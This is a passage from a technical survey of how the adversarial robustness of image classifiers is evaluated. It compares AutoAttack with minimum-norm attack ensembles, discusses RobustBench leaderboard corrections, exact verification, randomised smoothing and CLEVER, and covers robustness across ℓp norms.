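| Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The minimum-norm attack Fast Adaptive Boundary did worst on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with very noisy gradients. It found no errors beyond the images that the model already misclassified, so robust accuracy stayed at 79.3%. Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

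On ordinary adversarially trained models, the four attacks in AutoAttack mostly break the same images. Targeted APGD alone reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.28%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%, a difference of 24 images in 10,000. Combining the attacks makes a larger difference on some other defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, Fast Adaptive Boundary was the strongest single attack, reducing accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 33.6% for targeted APGD and 29.4% for all four together.

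### RobustBench and its leaders

The maintainers of RobustBench, the public leaderboard, run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the figures that developers submit. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues explain that such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably.

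The leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has produced. The highest entries in 2026 depend on which column one reads:

| Leaderboard | Highest AutoAttack figure | Highest best-known figure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% (MeanSparse) | 73.71% (Bartoldson and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% (MeanSparse) | 42.66% (Wang and colleagues) |
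| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% (MeanSparse) | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% (MeanSparse) | – |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust and ordinary models and lists only AutoAttack figures.

Developers add MeanSparse to a finished model to suppress small variations in its internal features. When its creators added it to the CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues, the AutoAttack figure rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, APGD then reduced the figure to 73.10% when testers replaced MeanSparse with an approximation for computing gradients. The modified model therefore ranks second, below the original. The same reversal happened with another CIFAR-10 model and, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, with the model from Wang and colleagues. The remaining two MeanSparse figures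 may well be too high for the same reason.

Such large corrections are rare. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, 16 have a best known figure below AutoAttack's. The gap is 0.13 points or less for 11 of them, and 0.4, 2.2, 3.1, 7.1 and 11.1 points for the other five. Testers found the four largest gaps by changing how the attack computes gradients, reusing adversarial examples from a related model, or restarting Square Attack 30 times, not by searching better for the minimum distance. The two figures agree for the other 82 models, but for many of them this may only be because nobody has published a stronger test.

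RobustBench may also be missing some of the best models. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest entry dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points under AutoAttack, but no entry on the ImageNet leaderboard leads the others by that much.

### Building a set of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack uses the same four attacks, with the same settings, for every model. Scionis and colleagues instead chose their attacks by measuring which ones worked well together. Their candidate pool contained seven minimum-norm methods: Fast Minimum-Norm, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and two versions of the primal-dual attack. It also included the random restarts and targeted runs described earlier.

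They measured computation in queries, where one query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded the best distance every ten queries. They could then calculate, without rerunning the attacks, how any combination of shorter runs would have performed.

They then built a combination, or ensemble, for each norm:

1. Start with no attacks.
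2. Consider every way of adding an attack or extending one already included, in blocks of 100 queries.
3. Calculate how much each option would raise the average attack optimality index, which measures closeness to the best distances known.
4. Divide each gain by the number of added queries, and choose the option with the highest result.
5. Repeat until the queries run out or no option helps.

Suppose one option raises the index by 0.6 points using 300 queries and another raises it by 0.3 points using 100. The second gains more per query, so it goes first. This greedy method is fast but doesn't guarantee the best ensemble.

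The researchers saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without repeating those queries.

An attack's individual ranking doesn't determine its share of an ensemble's queries. DDN had the highest ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench but received no queries in the ℓ2 ensemble. With a budget of 12,000 queries, 6,100 went to a primal-dual attack, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to APGDmin. An attack adds little to an ensemble if the other attacks already find the same errors.

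The 13 held-out models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, were not used to choose the attacks. Their average index was within 0.4 percentage points of the average for the 17 models used to build the ensembles, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new models.

### Where the ensembles find more errors

The next table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A positive difference means robust accuracy was lower under the ensemble, so the ensemble was the stronger test.

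| Norm | Ensemble stronger | Equal | AutoAttack stronger | Mean difference, CIFAR-10 | Mean difference, ImageNet | Mean difference, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | −0.1 points | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack therefore missed errors within the budget on at least 48 of the 1,000 test images. Two other ImageNet models had gaps of about four points.

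Of the 13 models, 12 were trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ0 attacks, so the ℓ2 results measure how well AutoAttack tests models under a norm they weren't trained to resist. Four of the 17 models used to build the ensembles were trained against ℓ2 attacks. On three of them, AutoAttack and the largest ensemble gave identical figures, and on the fourth, AutoAttack's was 0.1 points lower. The ensembles should have had an advantage on these four models, because they were chosen partly for their performance on them.

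The ℓ2 gaps don't imply that RobustBench's figures are inflated. RobustBench has an ℓ2 leaderboard only for CIFAR-10, and it tests ImageNet models under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was the slightly stronger test. But anyone who uses AutoAttack to measure an ℓ∞-trained ImageNet model's robustness to ℓ2 perturbations may overestimate it by several points.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that the ensembles gained little from extra queries under ℓ∞ because researchers have concentrated on that norm, and the attacks for it are already close to the best the pool can do. Under ℓ1, extra queries helped considerably. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on two of the 13 models with 4,000 queries, seven with 8,000 and ten with 12,000.

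On one CIFAR-10 model, both tests measured 67.8% robust accuracy under ℓ∞. They may not have caused errors on the same images, so counting only the images that withstood both tests could still lower the estimate.

### Did the ensembles have an unfair advantage?

The ensembles use their full query allowance on every image because they keep searching for smaller perturbations after the first error. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it is misclassified. On the held-out models under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per image on the model where no image survived and 6,691 on the model where 67.8% survived. These two figures imply that it uses roughly 9,800 queries on an image that survives all four of its attacks.

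On the ImageNet model with the largest gap, AutoAttack used an average of only 2,204 queries per image, compared with 12,000 for the ensemble. Stopping early can't explain the errors it missed, because it had already used about 9,800 queries on each of those images. The smallest ensemble, which uses 4,000 queries per image, measured 16.8% on the same model, so it broke at least 35 images that AutoAttack couldn't.

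AutoAttack's effective query budget is also smaller than 9,800, because about half of those queries go to Square Attack. Square Attack uses random search, which helps when gradients are misleading but is much weaker than the gradient attacks on most adversarially trained models.

The fixed-budget comparison also slightly favours AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles for their performance over the whole robustness curve, while AutoAttack targets the budget being tested.

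When the researchers compared whole curves, the ensembles did better. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles' optimality index matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. These results deserve less weight than the robust accuracies because AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results.

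Suppose AutoAttack measures 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. A straight line between these points gives 40% at 10/255, but a run at that budget might have given 30%. The line would then overstate the area under AutoAttack's curve and lower its score. Where the true curve lies above the line, the error would instead raise the score. Under ℓ∞, the average scores differ by only about 0.3 percentage points (99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack), so such errors could matter.

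The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. The pool didn't include Fast Adaptive Boundary or Square Attack, so the frontier leaves out any shorter distances that only they could find.

### A fixed test or an adjustable one

A fixed test makes results comparable because it runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. Nobody can make a defence look good by choosing a weak step size or too few steps. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. For a leaderboard, having one test that works acceptably on nearly every model matters more than finding the last few errors on each one.

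The drawback is that developers know the test in advance. A defence can do well because it interferes with these four attacks, whether or not its developers intended this. RobustBench therefore invites outside evaluations to complement AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also warn that its result may be unreliable. It did so for the two CIFAR-10 models with the largest corrections but not for MeanSparse, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that a result is reliable.

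The ensembles give the tester more information and more control over the number of queries. If AutoAttack fails on half the images on average, measuring ten points of the curve with it takes about 50,000 queries per image, four times as many as the largest ensemble needs for the whole curve. The ensembles are less useful to a tester who cares about only one budget, because AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at the standard ℓ∞ budgets and usually needed fewer queries.

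Every attack in the adjustable approach's pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the resulting ensembles can't faithfully test models that hide their gradients or contain parts without usable derivatives. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, Square Attack, for such cases. Adding black-box attacks to the pool would help, and the selection method would allow it.

Testers would also have to agree on which ensemble and how many queries to use. If one developer reports a 4,000-query result and another a 12,000-query result, the first model may look more robust only because it was tested with fewer queries. Scionis and colleagues have released their pool and ensembles, so a leaderboard could require the same ensemble and number of queries for every model.

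### Other automated tests

Several researchers have tried to improve AutoAttack while keeping a single budget. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduces a method that adapts the starting directions to each model instead of choosing them at random. AutoAttack spends most of its queries on images that never break, so the new method drops images that look too hard to break and spends more steps on the rest. The paper reports that the method was more efficient and reliable than AutoAttack on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 defences. Dropping an image too early could still miss an error.

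*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) introduces AutoAE, which automatically selects attacks from AutoAttack's components and sets the number of steps for each. It resembles the greedy method of Scionis and colleagues, but it optimises for one perturbation budget and doesn't produce a curve. An earlier method, Composite Adversarial Attacks, also searches for a good sequence of attacks, but the user has to choose the sequence's length and how to weigh success against computation.

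These methods search among existing attacks and settings. They can find a better combination of these when ordinary gradients describe the model well, but the MeanSparse corrections required testers to change how the attack computed gradients.

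## How close do attacks come to the true minimum distance?

All the attacks in a pool can miss the same error. The attack frontier then lies above the true minimum distances, and comparing the attacks with one another won't reveal the gap. To measure it, researchers need a proof that no error lies closer than some distance.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.042 and someone proves that no error lies within 0.038, the minimum distance must be between the two. Similarly, true robust accuracy on a test set lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every error within the budget.

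In the earlier curved example, where the margin is 1 − u − v², the gradient gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. The margin can't fall faster than the length of its gradient, √(1 + 4v²). Within an ℓ2 distance of 0.62 from the original image, this length is at most 1.59, so reducing the margin from 1 to 0 takes a distance of at least 1 / 1.59, or about 0.63. No error can therefore lie within 0.62 of the image. The true minimum is 0.87, and DeepFool's upper bound was 1.02.

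### How exact verification works

Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which case applies to each unit makes the whole network linear, and standard solvers can then determine exactly whether an error exists for that combination of cases.

Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the margin is 1.5 minus the sum of their outputs. A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that each output can reach 1, so it can't rule out a margin of −0.5. If it splits the range into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, one output is zero in each half, so the margin is at least 0.5 and no input in the range is misclassified.

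Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a verifier complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier uses looser bounds and leaves some images undecided. On small digit classifiers, the best lower bound from the incomplete verifiers they compared was less than half the true ℓ∞ minimum.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because each unit can double the number of cases, so 72 units can produce up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that showing an image has no error within a budget is coNP-complete for ReLU classifiers. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

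Testers can find the minimum distance with a verifier that decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, using the same binary search they use with fixed-budget attacks. The lower bound starts at zero, and an attack supplies the first upper bound. If the attack's distance is 0.042, six rounds narrow the interval to less than 0.001. The search avoids errors from missed adversarial examples because every "no" from the verifier proves that none exists within that radius. If the verifier runs out of time, the current interval is still valid, but wider than it would be after a completed search.

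Finding the minimum distance directly can be harder than checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) attempted the direct search under ℓ1 but could handle only the smaller digit networks, because without a preset budget the solver has to search a much larger region.

### Carlini–Wagner against the exact minimum

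In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used this binary search to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly. They also trained a second version using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method.

They took ten images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases per network and norm. Carlini–Wagner supplied the starting distance, and a complete verifier called Reluplex did the rest, to a precision of 0.001. Many cases ran out of time. The averages below cover only those that finished:

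| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner distance | True minimum | Average reduction per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Under ℓ∞, the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. Six solved cases are too few to say much about the ordinary network under ℓ1. The unsolved cases could also have larger gaps than the solved ones.

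Individual results were sometimes much worse. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, so the attack overestimated it by roughly 45% to 65%. Large overestimates also tended to occur together. For example, for an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's distances.

Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to local minima. The gradient at the original image often pointed away from the closest adversarial example. Gradient descent found that example when they first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps didn't help much. More random restarts may therefore not always fix a poor result.

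### Did adversarial training move the errors away?

A larger exact minimum distance proves that a model has become more robust, whereas a larger attack distance may only reflect gradient masking. The verifier solved 35 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases on both networks. In those 35 cases, adversarial training raised the mean true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The mean distance found by Carlini–Wagner rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18.

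No future attack can overturn the result for these cases. Adversarial training, which its inventors had tested only with attacks, did move the errors further away. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the closest error was nearer afterwards, by 12.8% on average.

Each of the 35 cases also measures the distance to a particular wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label only has to reach the nearest of the nine, and the average over solved cases may not reflect how that nearest distance changed.

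The study can't show that adversarial training has the same effect on a large classifier of colour photographs, or that Carlini–Wagner comes within 12% of the optimum there. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that doesn't work at large scale would probably also fail on a small problem, where a verifier could expose the failure. That makes success on a small network encouraging, but a larger network could still have problems that a 72-unit network doesn't.

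### Comparisons on more images

Tjeng and colleagues made exact verification two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They describe each ReLU with linear constraints and one variable that must be 0 or 1. If x is the unit's input, which lies between l and u, and y is its output, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces y to 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. Most of the speed comes from removing variables like a. A unit doesn't need one if the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative within the budget.

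The training method affects how many ReLUs remain undecided. After certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, one network with 4,804 ReLUs had only about 121 undecided per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. After adversarial training, the same architecture had about 546 undecided ReLUs per image, and the solver took 136 seconds.

The next table converts some of their ℓ∞ error rates into accuracies. "Errors found" counts every error the verifier found, including all those PGD found.

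| Dataset and training | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | After all errors found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial, fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| Digits, adversarial, convolutional | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| Digits, certified | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| Digits, certified | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
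| CIFAR-10, certified | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

Where the last two columns agree, the verifier settled every image and the robust accuracy is exact. PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.7 points on the adversarially trained network in the first row, but by almost ten points on the certified network at a budget of 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the image's minimum distance was close to the budget.

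Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison. They trained 18 small networks, nine for digits and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On more than 2,200 images per dataset, they compared the exact ℓ∞ minimum with the smallest distance found by any of seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge and random noise. The project took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one per image and network.

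The pool's mean distance was 4.1% above the true mean on digits and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Within CIFAR-10, the excess was 3.1% to 4.4% on the three adversarially trained networks and 1.4% to 2.1% on the ordinarily trained ones. Even so, the pool came within one brightness step of the minimum on at least 95% of the images for each adversarially trained network.

Single attacks did much worse:

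| Method | Excess over true mean, digits | Excess over true mean, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

Brendel–Bethge's 509% excess on CIFAR-10 also came from a bad configuration. It fell to 51% with a larger step size and 200 iterations instead of 5,000. The whole pool of attacks also did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with the settings that took less compute, with an excess of 2.0%.

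These averages leave out the images for which the solver couldn't prove an optimum, about 12% for digits and 16% for CIFAR-10. If those images are also harder to attack well, the true excess is larger.

An excess of 4% would raise a published accuracy figure only slightly. At 8/255, it would affect only images whose true minimum lies between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the tuning study described earlier, accuracy falls by about five points per brightness step, so the figure would be about 1.5 points too high. This estimate is rough because the excess was measured on networks far smaller than that model.

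### How far verifiers reach

Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but the number of parameters can be misleading. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 25 sets of test problems. One uses an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units in a known state. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on a graphics processor with the kind of case splitting described above.

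The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, are closer to the usual robustness test. Their designers limited them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to keep verification feasible, and the models classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ℓ∞ budget is 1/255, an eighth of the standard one, and each tool gets 100 seconds per image. The designers kept only images that PGD with 1,000 restarts could not attack successfully and a simple verifier could not prove robust, so the robustness of these images was still unresolved when the competition began.

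A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produces it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes one set of problems designed to catch verifiers that claim false proofs.

The best known accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%. At the same budget, the verifier settled all but 0.3% of the images for the certified network in the last row of the earlier table, but that network has a certified accuracy of only 22.4% and an ordinary accuracy of only 27%. It was easy to verify partly because its training favoured verification. Newer methods may certify more than this early one, but proving a figure near 73% for a leading model is far harder than any of the transformer problems.

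### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound without analysing the network's units. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If p is above one half, the new classifier's label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

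σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 97.7% of the copies "ship". Moving the image moves all the copies with it. The share labelled "ship" falls fastest if the network's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. For 97.7% of the copies to be on the "ship" side, that plane must be two standard deviations, or 0.5, from the image. Because this is the worst case, for any network a move shorter than 0.5 leaves "ship" with more than half the copies.

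The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all 100 copies get the same label, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.375. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to about 0.95.

The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their predicted labels. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't bound the original network's minimum distance. The method also suits ℓ2 much better than ℓ∞. Covering the standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 would require a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, half the full brightness range, the network would have to label about 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly.

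### CLEVER estimates a lower bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that large networks can also use. It starts from a valid bound, the one used on the curved example above: the margin divided by the steepest gradient anywhere within a chosen radius. For a large network, nobody can compute that steepest gradient exactly, so CLEVER estimates it:

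1. Pick 1,024 random points within the radius and record the largest gradient length, using the dual norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima, and take that end as the steepest gradient.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at the chosen radius.

An estimate that is too low makes the score too high. In the curved example, the gradient is steeper where v is larger. If sampling within a radius of 1 gave an estimate of 1.1, the score would be 1 / 1.1, or 0.91. The true minimum is 0.87, so there would be an error within the supposedly safe distance. No finite sample can rule out a steeper gradient between the sampled points. Smoothing also relies on samples, but it estimates a probability, for which statistics gives a reliable limit.

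Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows how a defence can inflate CLEVER scores. Rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels barely affects a classifier, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then gives a fragile model a high score, as if the model's output were constant. The jumps between levels break CLEVER's assumption that the gradient is bounded, so Goodfellow replaces them with very narrow ramps. The assumption then holds, but the score stays high because random samples almost never land on a ramp.

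In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treats the rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. With this change, the average ℓ2 score on an ImageNet network for the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with coarser brightness levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking transformations no longer raised it. This fix works only if the tester knows which part of the model hides the gradient. Goodfellow had warned that numerical errors can hide it too, and that CLEVER's output does not show when this happens.

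The CLEVER score can be too high even without a masking defence. Weng and colleagues compared ℓ2 CLEVER scores with Carlini–Wagner distances for 100 images on Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network. The attack found an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class.

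## Does robustness hold for larger perturbations and other norms?

A leaderboard entry gives a model's robust accuracy for one norm and one budget. Closely matched models often rank differently at other budgets under the same norm. Under other norms, a model can lose most of its robustness. One CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ keeps 66.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. Training for several norms at once prevents such large drops, but it usually gives somewhat less robustness in each norm than training for that norm alone.

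### Rankings at other budgets

Scionis and colleagues ranked their 30 defended models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets per norm, including some below the standard one. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

A model can move five places in the ranking because of a small difference in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 models ranked 9th to 14th are within 3.4 percentage points of one another. The top three ImageNet models at ℓ∞ 4/255 are within one percentage point, or ten images in 1,000.

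Larger leads can also reverse as the perturbation budget grows. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ has 70.3% robust accuracy, and one trained for three norms at once has 58.9%. At larger ℓ2 budgets, the three-norm model is more robust than the ℓ∞ model. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report just one pair of models whose order reverses only beyond the standard budget. Both are ImageNet models, with robust accuracies of 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255.

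### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each model's robustness curve with a defence frontier. For each image x, they take the largest minimum distance that any model in the pool achieves:

d_def(x) = the largest d_f(x) over all models f in the pool

Here d_f(x) is the smallest distance that their largest attack ensemble finds on model f. The frontier is the robustness curve of an imaginary model that does as well on every image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

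DOI(f) = (area under f's curve) / (area under the frontier)

Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends further, so each area is simply a mean distance. Take four images, with distances in units of 1/255:

| | Distances | Mean | DOI with A and B | DOI after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 6, 9, 13 | 7 | 7 / 8.25 = 0.85 | 7 / 11.25 = 0.62 |
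| Model B | 4, 7, 8, 5 | 6 | 6 / 8.25 = 0.73 | 6 / 11.25 = 0.53 |
| Model C | 5, 5, 20, 6 | 9 | – | 9 / 11.25 = 0.80 |
| Frontier of A and B | 4, 7, 9, 13 | 8.25 | 1 | – |
| Frontier of A, B and C | 5, 7, 20, 13 | 11.25 | – | 1 |

At a budget of 3/255, B has 100% robust accuracy and A has 75%. At 8/255, B has 0% and A has 50%. The index ranks A first because A's mean distance is larger.

Adding model C lowers the scores of A and B, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because all models share the same divisor, but a stronger attack could reverse it by shortening one model's distances more than the other's. Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released their pool so that everyone can compare new models with the same frontier.

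The index is based on areas, so it can hide a large difference at a single budget. The two ImageNet models that swap places under ℓ∞ have indices of 0.750 and 0.741, although one leads by almost nine points at 4/255.

Models can also differ in ways that don't show at a single budget. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index, 0.877, is third at 8/255, 1.2 points behind the leader. It must therefore be ahead of that leader at some other budgets, though these figures alone don't show whether those budgets are larger or smaller.

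### Robustness under other norms

The next table shows robust accuracy under the largest ensembles for five of the CIFAR-10 models. The first four have the highest index in the norm they were trained for. The last column gives each model's rank by index among all 20.

| Trained for | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Rank under ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 1, 16, 14, 13 |
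| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% | 12, 1, 2, 5 |
| ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 16, 3, 1, 3 |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 18, 18, 18, 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% | 15, 7, 3, 2 |

The models trained for ℓ2 and ℓ1 remain fairly robust under all three norms that have a standard budget, but the model trained for ℓ0 has almost no robustness under any norm except ℓ0.

The ranks partly depend on which models are in the pool. Of the 20 models, 12 were trained for ℓ∞, so a high rank is hardest to achieve under that norm. The model trained for three norms ranks 15th under ℓ∞, but 11 of the 14 models above it were trained for that norm.

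The model trained only for ℓ2 has higher robust accuracy than the model trained for three norms in all three columns. This doesn't show that training for ℓ2 alone is better, because the models come from different research groups and differ in more than their training norm.

All ten ImageNet models were trained for ℓ∞, but their accuracy differs greatly under other norms. Two of them have nearly the same accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 (45.3% and 46.1%), but at ℓ1 40 accuracy falls to 8.1% for the first and 36.1% for the second.

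The type of network may be one reason. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested two ℓ∞-trained ImageNet models from the same earlier study. The two had similar robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255, with 36.7% for the convolutional network and 35.6% for the vision transformer. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the convolutional network had 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%.

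### Why an ℓ∞ budget leaves out sparse changes

The standard ℓ∞ budget lets all 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255. The ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move 12 components across their whole range and leave the rest alone. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard budget, for comparison | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
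| Every component moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every component moves by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 12 components move by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

A ball is the set of all changes within a budget. Croce and Hein point out that an ℓ1 ball would need a radius of 96.38 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Conversely, a change to 12 components can be 32 times the ℓ∞ budget and still fit the ℓ1 budget, and ℓ∞ training never includes such a change.

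ℓ2 lies in between. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 that is spread evenly over the image moves each component by only 0.009, well within the ℓ∞ budget. Training for ℓ∞ therefore covers many ℓ2 changes but misses those concentrated in a few components. This fits the 62.7% that the ℓ∞-trained model keeps under ℓ2.

The ℓ∞-trained model does far worse against perturbations in the ℓ1 ball than in the ℓ∞ ball, even though the ℓ∞ ball has more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ times the volume in 3,072 dimensions. Volume is a poor predictor of which ball is harder to defend against because an attacker needs only one successful perturbation, and the corners of the ℓ1 ball extend far outside the ℓ∞ ball.

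A linear classifier can be robust to perturbations bounded in one norm but fragile to those bounded in another. Suppose classifier A has 3,072 weights of 0.01, classifier B has 100 weights of 0.3 and zeros elsewhere, and both have a margin of 1.

- An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin by 8/255 times the sum of the weights, which is 0.96 for A and 0.94 for B. Both classifiers withstand the attack.
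- An ℓ1 attacker can reduce it by 12 times the largest weight, which is 0.12 for A and 3.6 for B. Changing four components is enough to fool B, if those pixels have room to move.

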